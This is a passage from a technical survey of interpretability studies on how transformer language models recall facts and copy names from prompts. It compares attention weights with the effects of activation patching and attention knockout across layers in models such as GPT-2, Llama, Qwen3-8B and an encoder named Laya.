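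In these extraction events, attention does more than copy the most prominent association. On average, the answer ranked about 1,000th among the candidate tokens at the name's position, but first in the attention output. Some heads seem to store facts themselves. For 30.2% of the events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose value and output matrices link a token of the subject to the answer. For example, a head in layer 37 of GPT-2 links "iPod" to "Apple". The heads with such links are mostly in layers 24 to 45.

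A model therefore integrates a name in at least two steps. It first assembles information about the subject at the name's last token, in the early and middle layers. The prompt's last position then takes in part of that information in later layers. The attention weight on the name belongs to the second step, and it would transfer much less information if the vector at the name's last token still represented only the word "Wales".

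### Whether feed-forward networks or attention hold the fact

A year before Geva and colleagues, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had credited recall mainly to feed-forward networks in the middle layers. They used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They ran the model once normally and once with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which usually spoils the answer. They then repeated the noisy run, each time restoring one internal state from the normal run. The effect of a state is

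$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{noisy, state restored}}(\text{answer}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{answer})$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. At that token, the feed-forward contribution peaked at 6.6 points and the attention contribution at 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last position in the prompt, in later layers.

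Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward networks recall the fact and that attention then copies it to the last position. Layer 15 of 48 is less than a third of the way through the model, so the layers they call "middle" are not far from those Geva and colleagues call "early". The two accounts differ more about attention, which in Geva and colleagues' later account selects the answer and sometimes supplies it.

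Meng and colleagues also changed the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model would give a new answer, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence that the layer stored the original fact than it seems, because *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that editing layers other than those identified by causal tracing can also change a fact. The paper also notes that researchers usually restore several adjacent layers at once, ten in one of its examples, which limits how precisely tracing can locate anything.

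Attention in the earliest layers may matter more in other models. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found that this attention had a strong effect at the subject's last token in GPT-J, and suggested that the model was recognising the name and joining its parts. This would fit the Patchscopes results.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models, testing each on 100 facts it got right. In the GPT and Llama families, restoring early feed-forward networks at the subject's last token generally helped most. In Qwen 2.5 and the DeepSeek models derived from it, restoring early attention also had a large effect. Choe and colleagues concluded that Qwen models recall facts more through attention than through feed-forward networks.

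Their second test doesn't support that conclusion. They restored the subject's state but kept either attention or the feed-forward network corrupted in the layer where its effect was most concentrated. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, corrupting attention removed 8% of the restored effect and corrupting the feed-forward network removed 84%. In Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 11% and 89%.

Choe and colleagues put more trust in a third test, in which they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero. In the Qwen models, zeroing early attention greatly reduced the number of words related to the subject among the top predictions. But zeroing early attention at the last token of a name also stops the model from combining the name's parts, so the result may show that the model can't recognise the name rather than that attention stores the facts about it.

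### Tests on newer models

Results from newer models support the broad division between the two positions. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two sites in every language model it tested: early layers at the entity's tokens, and middle-to-late layers at the last position. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B used a similar pathway when the entity appeared in an image. The LLaVA models, which add image processing to existing language models, could not use their early feed-forward networks this way for images. The paper suggests that this is where their factual recall fails.

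In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) measured how much processing a name needs. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They took the vectors at the name from one layer and reused them in every later layer, so that processing at the name stopped there. Then they looked for the earliest layer at which they could stop it and the model still answered correctly.

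On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, although some facts needed processing up to layer 15 or even 20. In GPT-2, related words kept accumulating at the name until much later. The two results are compatible because the model needs only one fact to answer a prompt and can do so before it has gathered the rest.

Hochman and colleagues then tested which of the early layers were necessary. They passed Merkel's vectors through a chosen set of layers and, for the layers in between, used vectors from a prompt about another person, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the layers in between. In 33% of cases in Llama and 79% in Qwen, the necessary layers had gaps between them.

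For more than 80% of the facts in each model, a different set of layers could also produce the answer. These alternative sets ended much deeper, at layer 13.9 on average in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the models use the alternatives in ordinary runs. Even so, because the alternatives exist, it is risky to assign a fact to one layer based on a single successful intervention there.

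Their results also suggest that the model does not always complete the name's vectors before other positions use them. In one test, they gave the later layers the completed vectors but gave all the earlier layers another person's vectors. Llama then failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56.1%, so other positions had evidently needed information from the name before its vectors were complete. When Hochman and colleagues tested this directly, half of the main sets of layers in Llama and 64% in Qwen included at least one layer that had to pass information from the name to later tokens. In about 15% of all the sets they found, the first layer already had to do this.

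Hochman and colleagues also applied Patchscopes to names that span several tokens. The method recovered the full name from only 12.9% of the main sets of layers in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. They infer that a model can recall a fact without first resolving the name in an explicit stage. It is also possible that the vectors identify the subject in a form that the model can use to recall the fact but cannot turn back into a name.

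### Whether the answer arrives late or gradually

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, questioned whether extraction is a distinct late step. They treated GPT-2 as a network of connections between attention heads and feed-forward networks, cut the connections one at a time, and discarded those whose removal hardly affected the answer. The remaining connections formed a circuit for one type of fact, such as the languages of countries.

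In GPT-2 Medium, the circuits kept less than 10% of the network. On the facts used to build them, they ranked the right answer among the top ten tokens 73% of the time, compared with 98% for the full model. On other facts of the same types, the circuits did so 47% of the time and the full model 44%, so the circuits did not just fit the examples used to find them.

Yao and colleagues tracked the rank of "French" among the candidate tokens at the last position of the prompt "The official language of France is". The rank improved gradually through the early and middle layers, and "French" reached first place after the feed-forward network in layer 17. They contrast this with the late extraction that Geva and colleagues described.

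Much of the disagreement arises because the groups measured different things. An extraction event requires the answer to be the top token in the output of one attention layer. Yao and colleagues followed the running total at the last position, where the answer can rise for many layers before it comes first. Both descriptions can be true of the same run. In Yao and colleagues' example, a head in layer 14 attends to "France" and its output already includes "French", which is an extraction step. The rise isn't always gradual, since in TinyLlama the answer's rank improved sharply within a few layers.

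In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) asked after which layer the current position no longer needs the earlier tokens. They studied four models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. Three of them, Llama 2, Mistral and Yi, have 32 layers each and answered questions about the capitals of 194 countries. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz interfered with the vectors of all the earlier tokens from a chosen layer onwards.

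Freezing those vectors halfway through the model hardly affected accuracy. Replacing them with random vectors did little harm in roughly the last 30% of the layers, but reduced accuracy almost to chance when done much earlier. By those last layers, the current position already contained the information needed to name the capital.

They confirmed this by swapping the vectors at "Italy" for those at "France" in "What is the capital of Italy?". When they made the swap in the first two thirds of the model, the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", but in the last third it stayed "Rome". Any attention to "Italy" in those last layers therefore doesn't reliably show which country determines the answer. In GPT-2, the last third seems to matter more, since it contains many of the heads that link subjects to answers.

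The pattern also depends on the task. On questions about a supplied paragraph, Mistral 7B matched its normal accuracy only if Ben-Artzy and Schwartz left the earlier tokens unchanged until layer 30. They tested simple arithmetic on Llemma 7B, a model trained for mathematics, and found that skipping attention from any layer onwards reduced its accuracy to chance. They suggest that the model has to keep attending to the tokens in a sum because every one of them matters.

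### Questions that need two facts

When the relation comes after the name, the model can compute the answer at any position after the name, including those before the last. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied 889 prompts like "Mozart's mother is" in Llama 2 7B. They estimated how much each part of the model raises the probability of the answer, and through which positions.

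At "Mozart", the model can't yet distinguish a question about his mother from one about his father, because the text up to that point is the same. Yu and colleagues found that the vectors there did not favour "Maria" over "Leopold". The right answer was favoured only at the relation word ("mother") and the last position. They place the general information about the subject roughly in layers 7 to 20, and its combination with the relation in layers 20 to 31. The model therefore also integrates the name at "mother", and the last position can read "Maria" from there without attending to "Mozart".

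This causes trouble in questions with two steps, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model has to find Maria and then her husband, Leopold. Yu and colleagues compared the scores of three candidate answers in 568 such questions, all about people. The correct person scored highest in 52.3% of cases. In 42.4%, the answer to the first step scored highest, which here would be Maria. In the remaining 5.3%, the highest score went to the answer found by applying the second relation to the original subject, which here would be Mozart's own wife.

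When the model stopped at the first step, it relied more on the position of the first relation word. The upper layers at "mother" strongly favour "Maria". If the last position copies this information at layer 28, only layers 28 to 31 remain to look up Maria's husband. The copied information raises the score of "Leopold" a little and that of "Maria" much more. Attention to the right position can therefore produce the wrong answer if it occurs in too late a layer.

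Yu and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a mechanism that passes information from upper layers back to layer 6, where the model can process it again. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a set of two-step questions rose from 8.8% to 42.7%. They trained the mechanism on such tasks but did not train the original model further for the comparison, so some of the gain may come from the training itself.

### Facts stated in the prompt

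The process differs when the prompt supplies the fact, such as the name of the user's dog. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tested such prompts in Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers. Blocking attention from the answer position to "dog" made no difference in any window of five layers. Blocking attention to the dog's name removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, but only when applied to the last five layers. Patching the vectors at "dog" recovered nothing, so the model had not stored the name there. It read the name from where the prompt stated it, partly through other tokens. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* also reports that Qwen3-8B extracts a name from the prompt in the second half of its layers.

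## Copying a name from the prompt

When a prompt already contains the answer, the model doesn't need to recall it from training, and the last position can attend to it directly. If attention weights ever show which layers take in a name, they should do so here. He and colleagues studied this case in the base version of Qwen3-8B, which continues text instead of chatting.

He and colleagues put their 100 names into five short prompts that end with a request for the name. In three of the prompts the name comes at the end of a sentence, as in "The name printed on the badge is Einstein". In the fourth it comes first ("Einstein is my friend"). The fifth is a list of an apple, a mouse, Einstein and a flute, followed by the question of which item is a person's name. They counted an answer as exact if it repeated the name's tokens from the prompt, and as non-exact if it named the same person differently,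 such as "Albert" for "Einstein". They counted every other answer as a failure, whether it gave a wrong name, no name or garbled text.

### Which layers read the name

To find out which layers can read the name without help from the others, He and colleagues devised a method they call "genie-in-a-bottle". It gives only one window of layers access to the name. It needs a second copy of the prompt with an unrelated token in place of "Einstein", and has three steps:

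1. Run the original prompt up to the start of the window and save the vector at "Einstein".
2. Insert that vector at the same position in the second prompt, run the layers in the window, and save the vector at the last position.
3. Start a fresh run of the second prompt, insert the saved vector at the last position where the window ends, and let the model finish its answer.

Of the other positions, only the last can attend to the name's position, and only at layers inside the window. If the model still answers "Einstein", the last position must have got the name through attention at those layers.

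A second method, "attention lobotomy", sets chosen attention weights to zero after the softmax. Here it removes attention to the name in one window of eight layers. The table compares the two tests.

| Position of the window | Only this window can read the name | Only this window can't read it |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the model | No correct answers | Few or no failures |
| Around layer 20 | Peak for 8-layer windows, steep rise for 10 and 12 | Among the most failures |
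| Around layer 24 | Sharp drop for 8- and 10-layer windows | Almost no failures in four of the five prompts |
| Near the end | Partial recovery for 8 and 10 layers, best result for 12 | Among the most failures |

He and colleagues conclude that copying the name requires two groups of layers, both past the model's midpoint, and that these groups are also sufficient for it. Taken strictly, this can't be true of each group separately, because if the last group were sufficient by itself, cutting the group around layer 20 would do no harm. The conclusion holds only in their graded sense, in which a substantial effect is enough, and the two groups probably each do part of the copying.

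The first test also covers a favourable selection of cases. It used only the one-token names and four of the five prompts. He and colleagues dropped every example in which the model gave a wrong name or garbled text when the other tokens could not attend to the name. They also counted non-exact answers as successes. The result therefore shows where the last position gets the person's identity in cases where it can do so without relying on other tokens that have attended to the name, but not where the model copies the exact token.

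Window width can also change a curve of this kind. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL, either in several neighbouring layers at once or in one layer at a time. Restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed single-layer effects. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak. One possible reason is that several layers together do something that none of them does alone.

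This may be the case near layer 24. Counting from 0, the last eight layers of Qwen3-8B are 28 to 35, and the last twelve are 24 to 35. Near the end of the model, eight-layer windows recovered only some answers, but twelve-layer windows did best. The wider windows include more of the layers that seemed to matter little, so those layers may contribute when the last layers can also read the name.

In another test, He and colleagues again let only a ten-layer window read "Einstein", but now the layers outside the window could attend to an unrelated token, such as "Messi", at the same position. The success rate generally rose, most of all for late windows, although they had expected the competing name to lower it. They infer that early attention to the position helps later layers to read from it, whatever token is there, perhaps by marking the position as one that holds a person's name. A simpler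 explanation is that cutting attention disturbs the model, and this test cuts fewer connections. If He and colleagues are right, an early layer can attend to a name and be important for copying it without moving the name itself.

### Two causal peaks and one peak in attention

Cutting off Qwen3-8B's access to the name showed that reading it starts to matter roughly in the middle of the model. Losing access does the most harm in two places, one of which is the last layers. An inverse-U profile of attention to the name would instead suggest that the model reads the name in the middle layers and hardly uses it near the end.

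The closest attention-based comparison is with Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than Qwen3-8B but has the same number of layers. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) selected the model's 16 highest-scoring heads on 1,000 questions about stories. Researchers choose such heads by how much attention the heads give from the question to the supplied text (*DySCO*, 2026). All 16 heads are in layers 17 to 24, and none is in the last 11 layers. Using them to guess where Qwen3-8B reads a name would find the group around layer 20 but miss the one at the end. The guess would be unreliable anyway, because the models differ in size and answering a question about a story takes more than copying a name.

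Heads chosen for copying tend to be in later layers. *DySCO* describes an older definition of a retrieval head as one that attends to an earlier copy of the token the model is about to produce. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) scored the heads of two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models for long-range token recall and found high scores almost only in the second half of the layers. This fits He and colleagues' result better. Even *LayerCake*'s curve for concept words rises again in the last four layers of Llama 2, so it may be wrong to treat late attention as unimportant.

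### When the other tokens can't attend to the name

He and colleagues then cut a different set of connections. The last position could still attend to the whole prompt, but the other tokens, which they call context tokens, could no longer attend to the name.

The model often stopped copying the name exactly, even though the direct connection between the name and the last position was intact. Almost half the time it gave another name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". The paper's second example, "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien", is less convincing because the answer contains the original name. The people in the prompts are also famous. The model would have no other name to give for an unknown person, so it might fail differently on ordinary names.

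The model often failed outright on two of the prompts, the one about a friend and the one with the list. For example, it answered "Mouse" when the list contained Nobel. He and colleagues compared the last position's attention to the name before and after the cut, using the highest weight among the heads of each layer. In these two prompts, that attention fell sharply in the late layers. When they restored the original weights on the name, head by head, almost all the answers named the right person again.

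This is good evidence that the last position's attention to the name can control the answer. But that attention is hard to interpret by itself. In the same experiment, its size depended on what other tokens had attended to in earlier layers. In the other three prompts, the highest weight changed little or not at all, yet the model still often failed to repeat the exact name. So two runs can have similar attention profiles for a name and differ in whether the model copies it. The highest weight in a layer is a coarse measure, though, because it could stay the same while attention shifts from one head to another.

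Word order may explain why the cut did the most damage on those two prompts. In "The name printed on the badge is Einstein", the tokens that give the name its role come before it, so the vector at "Einstein" can encode that role. In "Einstein is my friend", the role comes after the name, so only later tokens can connect the name with the friend, and the cut stopped them from doing so. The same applies to the list, where the statement that one item is a person's name follows the items.

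*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that the vector at the name can still serve as an address, which a later token associates with the fact.

The context tokens can be useful with very little attention to the name. For the two difficult prompts, He and colleagues restored the context tokens' attention to the name in only two layers at a time, trying layers 5 and 6, 12 and 13, and 19 and 20. Each pair greatly increased the number of exact answers, and layers 5 and 6 seemed to work best overall. So the model can make the connection in different layers and does not need any particular pair.

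A plot of attention from only the last position will miss this step, because the attention that helps in layers 5 and 6 comes from other positions. Its effect appears at the last position more than ten layers later. A peak near layer 20 may show where the last position reads the name, but the information that directs attention to the name can come from much earlier layers.

### Whether the other tokens store the name

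Context tokens could help because they contain a copy of the name, or because they help the last position attend to the original. To distinguish these explanations, He and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the name but let the context tokens attend to it as usual. The last position could still have read the name from the context tokens if they had stored it, but almost all of the answers were wrong names or contained no name.

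He and colleagues conclude that these tokens mostly guide attention and don't store the name. The experiment shows that the last position couldn't recover the name from them. But a token could contain part of the information in a form that is useful only when combined with the name's own vector. The result also may not hold for every kind of token, since periods in GPT-2 and DeepSeek-Coder seemed to carry the content of the sentence before them.

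When He and colleagues added a phrase such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", the model gave more correct answers without attending to the name, although most answers were still wrong. An incorrect description didn't help, and "a human" barely helped. They infer that a correct description closely associated with the person can store the name.

Lucky guesses would also explain this pattern. They reject this explanation because "a physicist" could also mean Newton. But the model doesn't need a unique description to guess right some of the time, and Einstein is an obvious guess for a physicist, as Shakespeare is for a writer. A wrong profession would make such guesses worse, and "a human" wouldn't narrow them down. One could test this by keeping the description but blocking attention from it to the name. If the extra correct answers remained, they would come from guessing.

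### Finding one name among several

The results of He and colleagues come from one model and from prompts that each name one person. When a prompt names several people, the model must also identify which one the question is about. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied this problem in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their prompts contained up to 20 short statements, such as who loves which food, followed by a question about one of them.

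They describe three ways in which the model could find the answer:

- a positional mechanism, which looks for the statement at a certain place in the list;
- a lexical mechanism, which looks for the statement containing the word in the question;
- a reflexive mechanism, which follows a pointer to the answer token itself.

In an ordinary prompt, all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the vector at the last position of a second prompt and patched it into the original prompt. For example, the original prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and asks about Tim. The second prompt states that Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and asks about Ann. The model's answer to the original prompt after patching shows what the patched vector contained.

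| What the model uses from the patched vector | Answer |
|---|---|
| The place of the statement (second) | jam |
| The word in the question ("Ann") | ale |
| A pointer to the answer token ("pie") | pie |
| None of these | tea |

With 20 statements, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring statements. The model relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms there. The lexical mechanism was stronger when the answer came last in its statement, and the reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first.

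The last position first contains the pointer, which is information about where to find the answer, and then the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed this by changing the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that wasn't in the original prompt. Patching the last position just before retrieval didn't make the model say "cod", because there was no such token to retrieve, but patching it one layer later did.

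They combined the three mechanisms in a simple formula for the score of the answer in statement $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the statements that the three mechanisms point to, and the $w$ terms are their learned weights. The positional term is a bell curve, so it also favours nearby statements, and it is widest in the middle of the list. The other two terms each favour a single statement.

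For Gemma 2 2B on one task, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, worse than giving every statement the same probability (0.50). This understates the positional mechanism, because position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84 with the bell curve, depending on where in the statement the answer was. The other mechanisms clearly add something, but much of the improvement comes from allowing for imprecision about position.

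### How the pointer reaches the last position

The reflexive mechanism is a more detailed account of how context tokens may guide attention. In the prompt "Tim loves tea. Who loves tea?", the vector at "Tim" can't contain "tea", because "tea" comes later. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, "tea" in the statement takes in a pointer to "Tim". The word "tea" in the question then picks up the pointer by attending to the earlier "tea". The last position picks up the pointer from the question and then uses it to retrieve "Tim".

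They tested these steps with attention knockout in Gemma 2 2B, on a task about objects in boxes. Blocking the last position from attending to the key word in the question in layers 11 to 16 lowered accuracy from 98% to 37%. Also blocking its attention to the next token lowered accuracy to 8%, but blocking attention to that token alone lowered it by only one point. So the last position gets most of the key word's information directly from the key word, and some of it through the next token.

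The earlier step depended on the order of the answer and the key word. When the answer came first in its statement, accuracy fell to 6% when Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the key word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it in layers 8 to 12. When the answer came after the first word of its statement and the lexical mechanism could work, accuracy was still 90% when they stopped the key word from attending to any name or object in the statements at any layer.

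This fits the difference between He and colleagues' prompts. "Einstein is my friend" puts the answer before the words the question repeats, and the model failed most on this prompt and one other when later tokens couldn't attend to the name. Nobody has shown that Qwen3-8B uses the reflexive mechanism in that prompt, but the mechanism would explain both the failures and the benefit of restoring attention in early layers.

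A head's attention to a name can depend on other heads as well as on other tokens. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. Other heads detect that "John" has occurred twice and change the name movers' queries, which reduces their attention to "John". In Zhang and Nanda's runs on such sentences, the name movers gave the correct name an average weight of 0.58. That weight shows which name they copy, but not that other heads ruled out "John".

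Longer prompts can change the balance between these mechanisms. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the statements, the pattern at first stayed much the same. As they added more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first statement. The prompts used by He and colleagues are only a few sentences long, so their account of which layers and tokens matter may not hold for a name in a long document.

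### Copying the word and copying the concept

When Qwen3-8B answers "George" instead of "Orwell", it has identified the right person but not reproduced the exact word. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that models have token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, and separate concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word or name, even if it spans several tokens.

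To distinguish heads that copy only the next token from heads that carry a whole word, Feucht and colleagues used names and words that fill several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They placed one after a series of random tokens, repeated the series, and measured what each head added just before the word was due to appear again. A head that copies only the next token should make "w" more likely. If a head's output also makes "ax" more likely one step later, it is probably carrying the whole word. In all four models tested, the largest effect of any head on the second token of a random sequence was at most a third of the largest effect for real names.

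Token heads and concept heads attend to different parts of the same word. When Llama 2 7B is about to copy "windowpane", which is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". Feucht and colleagues measured this by multiplying attention weights by the length of the value vectors, which gives less weight to the attention sink. For "Emily Dickinson", the total in a layer profile could therefore mix attention to "Emily" for copying the first token with attention to "Dickinson" for identifying the poet.

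Feucht and colleagues then removed each group of heads by mean ablation. Without the concept heads, the models got worse at translating words and finding synonyms, but could still copy text. Without the token heads, they could no longer copy random tokens, but Llama 2 still translated well and could copy English words. The results for Pythia, the fourth model, were less clear. When the researchers removed 32 token heads from Llama 2 and asked it to copy a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. Llama 3, when asked to copy Python code, replaced a loop with a shorter expression that does the same thing.

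The information concept heads carry doesn't seem to depend on the language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama 2 translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a run that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to output the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) separated the two kinds of information within a word's vector. Arithmetic on the part that concept heads read worked better for relations of meaning, such as countries and their capitals, while arithmetic on the part that token heads read worked well for changes of form, such as "quick" to "quickly".

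The evidence doesn't support matching these heads with the two groups of layers in Qwen3-8B. Feucht and colleagues found concept heads mostly in early-to-middle layers, whereas no window of layers in the first half of Qwen3-8B could identify the person. Token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. The two studies also used different models, and He and colleagues didn't identify the heads in the windows they measured. Both studies found that a model can lose the exact word and keep the meaning.

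The vector at a name's last token may not contain the whole name. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) trained an extra input vector that prompts a model to write out a name from its last-token vector alone. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, reproduced the exact name 64% of the time, and 93% when it could also read the original sentence. Many of the failures without the sentence were close in meaning, and giving "New York City" for "NYC" would count as a failure, so the vector identifies the right entity more than 64% of the time.

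A model may therefore take the identity from the end of a name and return to the prompt for the exact tokens. This can't fully explain why Qwen3-8B loses exact names, since "Orwell" is a single token and the model could attend to it. The context tokens must contribute something else to exact copying, but the experiments by He and colleagues don't show what.

The two routes can also compete. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied texts in which a technician is "they" and a customer who appears later is "she". To choose the technician's next pronoun, a model can use the one linked to the technician, repeat the most recent one, or follow a stereotype about the job. A combination of these three tendencies accounted for 91 to 99.5% of the behaviour of ten models.

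Using the linked pronoun and using the stereotype both depended on a small set of heads that copy the occupation and pronoun as a unit. Repeating the most recent pronoun depended on many heads spread across the model. The evidence for exact layers is weaker, because the paper gives layer 14 as the best for the linked pronoun in OLMo 2 7B in one passage and layer 8 in another. But if these behaviors do differ in how many heads they use, a profile of each layer's highest weight could miss the repetition of the most recent pronoun, which relies on small contributions from many heads.

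## Attention mass set against measured effect, by layer and by head

A layer profile is easiest to judge when researchers also cut the same connections in the same model. In *Deneb-Vritra*, researchers at Intel did both with Laya, an encoder with 421 million parameters and 28 layers. Laya reads its whole input in both directions and picks one of several answer options instead of writing text.

### Names against descriptions

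Each option in Laya's input is a marker token followed by a name and a one-sentence description. Laya computes each option's score from the vector at its marker and picks the option with the highest score. The markers therefore serve the same purpose as the last position in a language model.

Normally an option's name and description agree, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them Laya relied on. To find out, the researchers moved each name to the next option's description and left everything else unchanged. Suppose a customer's message is about an invoice, and the options are "billing", "technical" and "other". After the swap, the name "billing" is paired with the description of technical problems, and the description of billing matters is paired with the name "other". If Laya still picks "billing", it has relied on the name.

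On 951 synthetic questions, the released version of Laya followed the name 52.7% of the time and picked the right description 29.8% of the time. A version the researchers fine-tuned on similar questions followed the name 58.8% of the time. They ran most of their experiments on this fine-tuned version, using a sample of 320 questions on which it followed the name 66.9% of the time.

### Cutting the markers' attention

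The researchers used attention knockout to stop each marker from attending to chosen tokens, in every head of either four neighbouring layers or all 28 layers. The table gives the percentage of questions on which Laya followed the name after the swap, and its accuracy with the names in their original places. Layers are numbered from 0.

| What the markers could not attend to | Layers | Followed the name | Accuracy, original names |
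|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | None | 66.9 | 90.3 |
| Their own option's name | 14–17 | 16.2 | 90.0 |
| Their own option's name | All | 3.8 | 90.6 |
| Their own option's description | 14–17 | 86.2 | 88.4 |
| The question | 14–17 | 66.6 | 90.9 |
| The text to be classified | All | 64.1 | 90.3 |

Information from the names evidently reaches the markers in the model's middle layers. Blocking layers 16 to 19 had about as large an effect as blocking layers 14 to 17, but blocking any four of the first eight layers changed the result by at most 0.6 points. The researchers had predicted in writing that those early layers would matter most.

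Accuracy stays at 90% because the description is enough when it agrees with the name. The model may still use the name in ordinary questions. When the researchers deleted all the descriptions, blocking the names in layers 14 to 17 lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 61.5%.

The question is a useful control because it gets a lot of attention. In the middle layers, an average of 27.4% of the markers' attention goes to the question, more than twice the share that goes to their own names even in the layers where names get most. Yet blocking attention to the question changed the rate of name-following by no more than 2.8 points in any four-layer window. The question gets some of this attention because it is long, but its share of attention is still about 1.8 times its 14.9% share of the tokens. Perhaps blocking it has little effect because the options already make clear what it asks.

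The markers give nearly a third of their attention in the last layer to the text to be classified, but blocking their attention to it in all 28 layers did not reduce accuracy. Laya needs information from the text to classify it, so that information must reach the markers in another way. The names and descriptions can attend to the text and pass information from it to the markers, and two small attention layers after the encoder mix all the tokens again.

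Activation patching points to the same layers as the knockouts. The researchers copied vectors from a run with the original names into a run with the swapped names and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{swapped}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{swapped}}}$$

$m$ is the score of the option with the correct description minus the highest score among the other options, so $R$ is 1 for a complete repair and 0 for no repair. The table shows the results on two of the four sets of options.

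| Vectors restored | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the markers | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| At the names | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Up to layer 15, repairing the names undoes most of the damage, because their information has not yet been transferred to the markers. By layer 20, the markers contain nearly all the information from the names that the decision depends on. For the other two sets of options, the transfer also comes at layer 16 but is more gradual.

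### How well attention predicts the layers

The researchers then divided the model into 13 windows of four layers to compare attention mass with effect. For each window, they measured the markers' average attention to their own names and how much name-following dropped when they blocked that attention. The rank correlation between the two was 0.73, so blocking tended to reduce name-following more in windows where the markers attended more to their names.

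That correlation is weaker evidence than 13 independent points would provide, because the windows overlap. They cover layers 0 to 3, 2 to 5, 4 to 7 and so on, and each shares half its layers with the next. Layer 16, for example, raises both the attention and the effect in two windows. Only seven windows of four layers fit into the model without overlapping. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.73 from 13 independent points would have a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.9, while the interval for the same correlation from seven points would include zero. The researchers call the result suggestive.

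The names get the most attention in layers 5, 6, 13, 16, 17 and 20. Blocking attention to the names in one layer at a time lowered name-following by at least five points only in layers 13, 16, 17 and 20, with the largest drop, 41.2 points, in layer 16. The attention peaks therefore include every layer that mattered by this test, but also layers 5 and 6, where blocking made no difference. Taking the first peak as the place where Laya reads the name would be wrong by about ten layers.

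Layers 5 and 6 may well move information about the name to the markers, since a knockout there would do no harm if later layers moved it again. A simple classifier trained on the marker vectors identified the option's name with at least 90% accuracy from layer 0 on. In layer 0, 87.7% of the markers' attention goes to markers, so very little attention is enough to make a name identifiable. But restoring the original marker vectors before layer 13 repaired almost nothing, so this information did not determine the decision.

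Two models can also have almost the same attention profile but behave differently. The researchers trained another version of Laya on extra examples in which the names were changed, sometimes by moving them to the wrong descriptions. This version followed the name on only 10.9% of the 951 questions, although its attention to names across the layers was almost the same as the original's. When the researchers stopped its markers from attending to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, it followed the name on 55.9% of the sample. It still reads the names in the middle layers, but the descriptions normally outweigh them.

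### Why the heads give a different answer

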